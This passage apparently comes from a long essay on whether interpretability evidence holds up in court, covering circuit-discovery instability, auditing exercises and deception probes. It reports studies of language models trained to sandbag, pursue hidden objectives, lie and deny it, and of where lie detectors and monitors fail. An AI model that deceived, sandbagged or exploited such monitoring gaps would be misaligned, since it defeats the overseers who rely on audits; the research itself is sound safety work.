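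An expert giving this kind of opinion should state the model version, the baseline, how absent features were treated, and the question she is answering. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. If the features interact, as in the loan rule, she should also report the outcomes themselves. A four-row table shows everything that rule does, and the attribution only summarizes it.

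| Legal claim | Is an exact attribution enough? |
|---|---|
| These factors cost the applicant the most points against a stated comparison group | Yes |
| The lender's stated reason was false | Yes, if the factor scores zero against every comparison group the rules allow |
| Longer tenure would have got her the loan | No; the expert should change the tenure and rerun the model |
| The model never uses a protected characteristic | No; the expert should inspect the formula or test every combination |

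A small average SHAP value does not prove that a model never relied on a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how practitioners average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many people and discard the feature if the result is small. But a disability flag that decides the outcome for one applicant in a thousand, and has no effect on the rest, can have an average of only 0.001, and that applicant would still have a strong case.

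Proving which factor counted may not win the case either. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who contests a refusal because it was based on her neighbourhood's default rate. An attribution could help establish that the neighbourhood counted, but she also has to argue that the lender should not have used it, which no attribution score can settle.

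## Whether two analysts would report the same circuit

Two experts who agree on the model, the applicant and the baseline will get the same Shapley values if they compute them exactly. Circuit discovery leaves far more to the analyst, who chooses the prompts, the activations to patch in, the measure of the model's behaviour and the threshold for dropping weak connections. She can usually cite a published paper for whatever she chooses. An auditor who reruns the developer's code should get the developer's circuit, but one who makes her own choices may get a different circuit and report something different about the model.

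Analysts have no agreed standards for making these choices, which is interpretability's weakest point under the Daubert factors. The lack of standards would matter little if every reasonable choice led to the same conclusion.

### Flip rate and modal share

Suppose ten analysts study the same behaviour in the same model. Six report that it arises in the early layers and four that it arises in the late ones. The ten analysts form 45 pairs, and 6 × 4 = 24 of those pairs disagree, so the chance that two randomly chosen analysts contradict each other is 24/45, or 0.53. This is the flip rate. The modal share is the proportion who report the commonest finding, here 0.60. If *n*_c of *N* analyses lead to statement *c*, then

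flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

modal share = (largest *n*_c) / *N*

The modal share doesn't show how scattered the other findings are. If the four dissenters had each named a different place, the modal share would still be 0.60, but the flip rate would rise to 0.67.

In August 2026, Mahale applied both measures to GPT-2 small on the task from Wang and colleagues' study, in which the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Mahale identified seven choices an analyst has to make, including the metric, how components are disabled and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 15,840 analyses, which Mahale registered publicly before running them. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a structured statement for the AI Act's technical documentation, covering the circuit's size and layers.

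Only 7,561 of the analyses produced a statement. Among these, the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, and the most common one made up 41.1% of the total. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since one placed the mechanism in the early layers and the other in the late layers. In the median pair, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both (a Jaccard index of 0.04).

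A regulator could not solve the problem by standardising only the metric, the most influential choice, because doing so lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more, although no analyst chose it directly, because the rule for cutting off weak connections determined it. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, about 27% of pairs still disagreed.

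That 27% is an average of very different figures. The table gives the flip rate at six of the ten circuit sizes, and the rate for random circuits of the same size.

| Connections in circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
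| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, as did all those with 5,000. Excluding these two groups, the flip rate among circuits of equal size is about 45%. Analysts can therefore agree completely if they keep thousands of connections, but a circuit that large explains much less about the model.

Discovered circuits with up to 200 connections were steadier than random ones, so the methods seem to respond to something in the model. But with 500 to 2,000 connections, the discovered circuits were less steady than random ones, probably because a large random circuit touches every part of the network, so the program that writes the statements produces similar ones for all such circuits.

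### A rule for filing circuits

Mahale proposes that a developer should list the choices a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The developer would then run the combinations and report the modal share, the flip rate and the analyses it discarded, along with a breakdown by group. It could file a statement only if

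modal share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of dissenting analyses that the regulator will tolerate. With α at 10%, at least nine in ten analyses must agree. The ten analysts above would fail this test, and so would Mahale's commonest statement, which would need a tolerance of 59%.

Developers can already get software that drafts such filings. The makers of Glassbox, an open-source toolkit, advertise circuit analysis as a requirement of Annex IV of the AI Act, though they warn on its download page that its output does not guarantee compliance. Mahale's rule would require a company filing such a document to show how much the circuit depended on the settings.

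The rule is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which metric or patching method is correct. But the developer draws up the list of options, so it can raise the modal share by leaving out those that give awkward results. An opposing expert or an official would need the right to add options. The developer can also raise the share by making its statement vaguer. For example, "Some attention heads contribute to this behaviour" would hold under almost any settings, but it would give the regulator almost no information.

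### Reasons to discount the 73%

The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication with 924 analyses on Pythia-160m, another small language model, but had not run it when the paper appeared. No results seem to have come out by early December 2026. A larger model has more components where analysts could locate a mechanism, but Mahale does not claim to know whether this would raise or lower the flip rate.

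More than half of the analyses produced no statement and were discarded. Many more were discarded for some metrics than for others, so the remaining 7,561 are not a balanced sample. One of the seven discovery objectives in the software's documentation did not run at all on the software's own standard example. Mahale had fixed the rules in advance and so did not repair it, but a practising analyst would have noticed the failure and tried something else.

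Some of the surviving circuits hardly perform the task. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from about 51% to 95%, and guessing between the two names would be right half the time. A careful analyst would not submit a circuit that does little better than guessing. Removing such circuits might lower the flip rate considerably, since a third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections.

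The study also treats every published setting as defensible. Social scientists, who also rerun an analysis in every plausible way and report the spread of results, have argued about this problem for years. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, objects that the analyses in such a collection can answer different questions. For example, a researcher estimating how much union membership raises wages must decide whether to compare only workers in the same occupation. If joining a union helps people into better-paid occupations, that comparison removes part of the effect she wants to measure. When Okubo pooled all the analyses, one in five gave a negative effect and the finding looked fragile. After sorting them by their assumptions about cause and effect, Okubo found a positive and statistically significant effect under each of the six sets of assumptions that allowed an estimate.

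Circuit analysts also ask different questions, sometimes without noticing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that an analyst who replaces activations with zeros removes even the information that a name is needed, so her circuit must include the components that work this out. If she replaces them with an average over similar sentences, that information survives, and her circuit needs only the components that pick the right name. Two analysts using different methods could therefore report different circuits without either being wrong. Some of Mahale's flips may have this cause, which one could test by calculating the flip rate separately for each way of disabling components.

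The 73% flip rate is best read as the disagreement within one piece of software on one task. Mahale expects the true disagreement across the field to be larger, because the software lacks at least one defensible way of disabling components, but adding the missing analyses would lower the rate if they mostly produced the most common statement. The rate is still high enough that an expert who presents a single circuit should have to show what happens under other settings.

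### Why the circuits change

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small separately for each input. A connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. Exact calculation is slow, so most analysts use a shortcut, and with one common shortcut the variation was often larger than the average. Analysts average these noisy scores and keep the connections above some cut-off, so a small change in the data can move many connections across the cut-off.

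Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original prompts, and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They did this for three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. Pairs of circuits for the same model and task had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits were more alike when the researchers paraphrased the prompts (0.80) or generated new ones (0.79). They were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is a concern for auditors, who mostly deal with models far larger than either.

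A method's settings could affect the circuit even more than the data. On a task about completing a range of years, two configurations of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for one of the Llama models. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's about equally often, in 19% and 20% of cases, but the circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). An expert could have presented either circuit as about equally faithful to the full model by that measure.

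Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets to be described as stable. Their own circuits average well below this. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit can score low even if its main connections stay the same and only minor ones change. Some of their circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. On the "Mary and John" task, most of the circuits for the same Llama model disagreed with it on 69% of prompts.

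Analysts usually defend a circuit by its faithfulness score, but the score depends on how they calculate it. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven well-known studies had disabled components in the same way. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit that completes "Mary" recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0% for the same circuit.

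Even the order of two simple calculations can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, and the circuit does so by 2 points on both. Averaging the points first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. When Miller and colleagues switched from the first calculation to the second on the real circuit, its score rose substantially.

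The recovered preference also varied widely between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average and badly on many individual prompts. This would be a serious weakness in a case like the epileptic man's, which depends on one reply. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, contains most of what produces it and has no unnecessary parts. Of six circuits from the research literature, those built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

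Two analysts who know the program a model runs can still disagree about its circuit, because the result depends on how they test each connection. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny networks that a compiler produces directly from a written program. In one network, a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs in the circuit under the first test but not the second. Earlier researchers had tested three discovery algorithms that replaced activations with values from other inputs, but compared their results with a reference circuit based on zeros, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference to the algorithms, all three found it perfectly.

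This result helps the defenders of circuits, because some apparent failures came from mismatched definitions. But it also means that a set of prompts has no single circuit until someone specifies how to disable the rest of the network. An expert who testifies that she found the circuit behind a refusal, without saying how she disabled the rest, has made an incomplete claim.

### Several explanations that all fit

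More data and better approximations would reduce the noise in the scores, but they can't help if several explanations would fit the model equally well with any amount of data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. The researchers found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

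Those were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues do not claim that the instability in language models proves the same thing. Some of that instability may be ordinary noise that better methods would remove.

Whether non-identifiability matters to a court depends on what the expert claims. In the chatbot case, the plaintiff's expert testified that subtracting a direction from the activations made harmful replies rarer. That finding would still be true if the defence found a second direction with the same effect, but it would be false to claim that her direction was the only cause.

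### Different circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits can also look different but describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which the model is given a random series of words, later given the beginning of the series again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a mixed group for comparison, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

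Circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections. An analyst with one circuit from each frequency band could easily have reported that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped with words from the other bands. A core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The computation also still worked when internal activations were swapped between bands. Results were similar on a second task, matching verbs to their subjects.

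To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in six models that used different components for the two rules. The tests could still have missed very small effects in the copying task, or differences finer than whole components.

Mahale's results seem to contradict this. Using Bayat Makou and colleagues' measures, Mahale found that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Given how often the circuits were right, chance would produce almost the same figure. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. If the circuits had been alternative versions of one mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on the same prompts.

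The studies varied different things, so both may be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but used one discovery method, and in the larger models their circuits did most of what the full model could do. Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that barely worked, which would naturally disagree because their answers were close to random. At the largest sizes, Mahale's circuits agreed on 92% of prompts, and the low kappa there mostly reflects rare mistakes on different sentences.

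Based on the copying study, an auditor could extract the circuit several times, keep the connections that appear in most runs, and test every circuit on every group of prompts before she claims that two mechanisms exist. She should also disable everything outside the listed connections when she measures accuracy. Many studies leave on all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, and in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were.

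### What a fixed protocol would settle

If analysts disagree because they make different choices, a standards body could set the prompts, metric, patching method and cut-off for everyone. The flip rate would then fall to nearly zero. Other forms of technical evidence rely on fixed procedures, and an expert who followed one would have a good answer to the Daubert question about standards and controls.

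The most impressive step in this direction is a method that Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, designed to work with any discovery algorithm. It deletes a random part of the dataset, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit only if the algorithm selects it in more than a set share of the runs, τ. The researchers prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the resulting circuit would not change if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples in the original dataset. Here

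*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log(*p*), rounded down

and *p* is the chance of deleting each example in a run. In their main experiments on image classifiers, τ was 0.95 and *p* was 0.6, so *r* was 1. The guarantee covered a change to a single picture. With the same τ, a guarantee against 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. The method also produced better circuits. For GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" task, the certified circuit was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58% fewer connections.

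If *r* is large enough, this would answer the complaint that the expert picked convenient examples. An opponent who used a different algorithm or a different way of disabling components could still object, because the proof holds those choices fixed. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model's behaviour.

A fixed protocol would also stop a developer from trying different settings until it finds a circuit that supports the statement it wants to file. Laken did something similar when he rescanned Semrau after an unfavorable result.

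A protocol can't make the statement true, as Mahale's random circuits show most clearly. Every random circuit with 1,000 connections led to the same statement, so a rule that required all analysts to pick a random circuit of that size would produce a flip rate of zero and a modal share of 100%. The statement would pass the filing test at any tolerance, even though nobody had discovered anything about the model. Mahale's criterion should therefore also require the developer to show that random circuits of the same size do not pass.

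A standards body could also choose a poor method in good faith. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG had the best average results on a public benchmark for circuit discovery, so it would have been a natural choice for a standard in 2025. They compared it with ACDC, an older and slower method, on the copying task. At equal circuit size, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the larger models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG might have done better with larger circuits or on other tasks. But if a regulator had required it at that size, every laboratory would have agreed on a circuit that could barely perform the task. This is why PCAST's definition of foundational validity requires accuracy as well as reproducibility.

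Lan and colleagues see a related danger in their own proposed guidelines: a study may seem more rigorous than it is because it passes a checklist. They want minimal requirements that leave analysts free to choose their methods. Their proposal is partly modelled on MIAME, a biology standard for experiments that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. It sets out what researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat the work.

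A similar standard for circuits would require the analyst to disclose the prompts, how she disabled components, the metric, the cut-off, the random seeds and every analysis that failed. She would also state what her circuit is meant to explain, such as how the model picks between two names once it has predicted that a name comes next. An opposing expert could then change one setting at a time and show the judge which settings the conclusion depends on.

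## How often internal inspection reaches the right answer

A finding that holds up under every defensible setting can still be false. To measure how often internal inspection gets the right answer, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. These auditing exercises resemble the tests that eventually measured fingerprint examiners' error rate, but they are much smaller.

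### A model with 52 false beliefs

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran the best-known exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes how they trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score, then trained it to hide them. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. The model also learned to exploit biases that they had held back from part of its training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count this result among the best evidence in the field that a model adopted a planted objective.

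Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the result in support of interpretability tools, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which it needed. The training data included documents describing the false beliefs, and a team could have found the objective by searching them for "reward model", without examining any activations. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed some teams with only the weights and others with only the data.

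The exercise also can't measure the false alarm rate, because every team examined the same model, which had the problem they were looking for. The miss rate is uncertain too, because three successes in three attempts are compatible with a rate as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/3)). That bound applies only to similar teams examining this model.

*Diff Mining* later recovered traces of the same objective by comparing a model's next-word predictions before and after the training. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs. This method needs the earlier version of the model but no activations.

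### Internal and behavioural tools side by side

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others.

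An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool was behavioural and raised the success rate to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote varied text openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format.

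The five internal tools did less well. One of them, honesty steering, adds a pattern to the activations that should make the model more honest. It cut the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false leads. The effect of the tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with an internal tool | Plain-text continuation |
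|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Milder | About zero | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points | Gain of 2.1 points at most |

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised the number to 8. But two behavioural tools each revealed it in 15. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found that both internal and behavioural methods can help, using three families of models trained to keep secrets.

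These results count against the claim that auditors need internal evidence to find hidden properties, at least for behaviours that show up in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about a model that behaves perfectly until after its release. The agent also made poor use of good leads. When the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, so a better investigator might learn more from the same tools.

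An auditor couldn't report 58% as a detection rate, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses for each right one. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### An exercise with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute included benign models in its exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly on a test of it. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

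A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model at the end of each stage.

| Model | Truth | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
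| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. After the first stage, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. The model it suspected most, Yew, was a copy of the small model it had been given as an honest reference, with added layers that did nothing. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model.

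In the first stage, the team relied mainly on transcripts and on prompts meant to bring out hidden ability. Its deception probes would have been more useful, because they gave Cedar raised scores on many tests. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, because they also reacted to double negatives and one of the probes for Oak failed the team's own checks. An auditor who doesn't know how reliable a probe is would have the same problem, even if the probe happened to be right.

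The team finally caught Cedar by training it on a single correct answer, after which its scores rose sharply. This method requires permission to alter the model but no understanding of its internals. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

### Deception probes on new lies and new models

A probe's errors are much easier to measure than a team's, because researchers can test a probe on thousands of responses. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of identical factual statements, with the model instructed to be honest in one version and dishonest in the other. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading.

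Seth and Sankarapu report an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a probe also requires a threshold, the score that triggers an alarm. The 95–99% detection rate that Seth and Sankarapu cite comes from this same probe, at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses.

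Cooney and colleagues, also at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each response before setting the threshold. The code instead set the threshold from the scores of individual words and word fragments, pooled across all responses. When Cooney and colleagues calculated the threshold as the paper describes, detection on one of the tests fell from 96% to 73.2%.

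A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss most deception at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The deceptive transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The false-alarm rates are per turn, so at the 2% rate, an honest 20-turn transcript would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

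Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that catch lies a model is instructed to tell also catch lies it learned to tell in training. They trained 13 models to hide something. One assumed the user was a woman and used feminine word endings in French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and guessing scores 0.5.

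| Detector | Lies under instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another AI reading the model's written reasoning | About 0.95 | 0.82 |

The last detector had an advantage, because the researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed. The drop in the other rows is a serious problem for auditors, who worry most about lies that nobody instructed the model to tell.

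Some probes may have learned to detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked models for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the replies "(13)" and "[11]". Only the false reply follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance on such pairs, which suggests that they were partly detecting disobedience. In another test, the models played characters such as a flat-earther. A version of the "did you lie?" probe fell from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.33 when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on examples where obeying meant answering falsely, and it scored 0.98 on the character test.

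Probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) transferred well between several kinds of truth but did poorly on sycophantic lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another.

The best recent results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI. It trained more powerful probes on about 153,000 conversations and tested them on AI agents carrying out secret side tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than another AI that read the agent's actions. This is good evidence that internal monitoring can outperform behavioural monitoring when the behavioural monitor can't see the agent's reasoning.

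The probe's advantage disappeared in tests for hidden goals. The researchers asked eight models whether they had particular goals. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three. Its median was 0.908, compared with 0.913 for a simpler measure. For that measure, the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". An auditor who can see output probabilities could use the simpler measure without access to activations.

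### What a flag or a clear reading is worth

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. A flagged response is therefore deceptive with a probability of 95/194, or 49%. In general, if π is the share of responses that are deceptive, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

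P(deceptive | flagged) = π*s* / [π*s* + (1 − π)*f*]

P(deceptive | clear) = π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

The table keeps π and *f* at 1% and varies the detection rate, using the original figure, the corrected one, a hypothetical 50% and the rate from *AgentDecept*.

| Detection rate | Flagged responses that are deceptive | Clear responses that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 0.05% |
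| 73.2% | 43% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 18.9% | 16% | 0.8% |

A company could use any of these probes to choose which responses to check by hand. But without other evidence, even the best probe falls just short of showing that a particular response was more likely than not deceptive, which is the civil standard of proof.

The chance that a response is a lie after a clear reading is only 0.05%, partly because just 1% of the responses were lies to begin with. If the probe catches 95% of lies in the laboratory but only 50% in real use, that chance is ten times as high as the auditor thinks. The false-alarm rate may also change. If it rises to 5% on unusual but honest text, only 16% of the best probe's flags are correct.

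To judge a whole model, an auditor must compare the number of flags with the number expected from false alarms alone. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 10,000 responses from a completely honest model would produce about 100 flags, usually between 80 and 120. A model that deceives once in a thousand responses would produce about 109, which is well within that range. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but the auditor would also need to know this model's false-alarm rate very precisely, because a rate of 1.1% with no deception would produce about 110 flags.

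The probe's misses may also cluster in one kind of situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users, the model behaved normally. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but it flagged only 2% of its denials to free users, no more than it would flag by mistake. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while it is dealing with free users. An auditor who tested only the free version could therefore wrongly conclude that the model has no such goal, however many tests they ran.

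### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The main reason to doubt all these figures is that researchers planted the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to read, and that a behaviour which develops gradually in ordinary training might be spread more thinly through the model. Averaged over all the tools, their agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If the method of planting can more than double the success rate, nobody can assume that either figure applies to an objective that develops in ordinary training.

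Planting a behavior can also make it harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned directly to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no plan for investigators to find. The models may not even have represented themselves as sandbagging. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may simply have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. If so, a deception probe's failure to flag the answer isn't an error.

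It is hard to score a probe fairly when it is unclear whether the model held the belief being tested. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, a probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on a model that deliberately did badly on maths questions and denied it. The researchers argue, with some supporting evidence, that the model may not have held the relevant belief when they asked. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but anyone defending a probe could excuse its misses in the same way.

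Cooney and colleagues warn that tests using planted beliefs are circular, because researchers have to confirm that the model holds the belief, so a belief enters the test only if some method has already detected it. Cooney's team reduced the problem by checking whether the model used the belief in unfamiliar tasks. The better of their models with a secret about the user's gender acted on it in 78% of new situations where gender was relevant.

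Political censorship provides a more natural test because developers trained the models to censor for reasons unrelated to testing lie detectors. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked Chinese models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had the knowledge.

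Internal methods did fairly well, but so did simpler ones. Casademunt and colleagues asked each of two models to judge its own answer as if another model had written it, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. A probe did about as well for one model and worse for the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on five of six models. Both studies left out ambiguous answers, which made the task easier. The ground truth is also only partial, because a claim about Tiananmen can be checked in a history book, but no such reference exists for a model's undisclosed goal.

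Real incidents could also provide partial answers. If a developer keeps the activations from a case where a model was caught misbehaving, researchers can run their detectors on them without having to plant the misbehaviour themselves. But such a collection contains only behaviour that something else has already exposed.

Auditors could also estimate how many problems they missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 natural problems in a model, a second team working separately finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two teams together found 16 and missed 4. The estimate is too low if some problems are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, which seems likely for hidden objectives, but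 it would still be better than no estimate.

### Why presence is easier to prove

Doubts about planted behaviours matter less when a search finds something, because the auditor can test the finding like any other lead, whatever the tool's success rate.

If the search finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how often the search misses. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and her search never raises a false alarm. If the search succeeds 58% of the time, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, finding nothing lowers her estimate to 2.2%. If it succeeds 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest models, her estimate falls only to 3.9%.

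A claim that a model has no hidden objectives also covers objectives that nobody has thought of. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes tested whether denials of specific goals were honest, so an auditor would have to ask about the right goal. A model could honestly deny 100 possible goals while pursuing one the auditor hadn't asked about.

Cooney and colleagues describe what it would take to support a claim that something is absent from a model, such as a claim that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The detector's miss rate would have to be low in tests and stay low in real use. The test models would need to be as hard to read as a model that has gone through a leading developer's full training. Researchers would also have to rule out that a model makes its lies easy to detect during the test and hides them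 better afterwards. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support such claims, though they may still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

### Guarantees from compact proofs

A mathematical proof could in principle settle a claim that something is absent from a model, with no error rate. Wu and colleagues used one such method, called compact proofs, to guarantee a minimum accuracy for their small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this guarantee covers the worst case, so a wrong explanation can make the guarantee weak or the proof slow, but it can't make the guarantee false.

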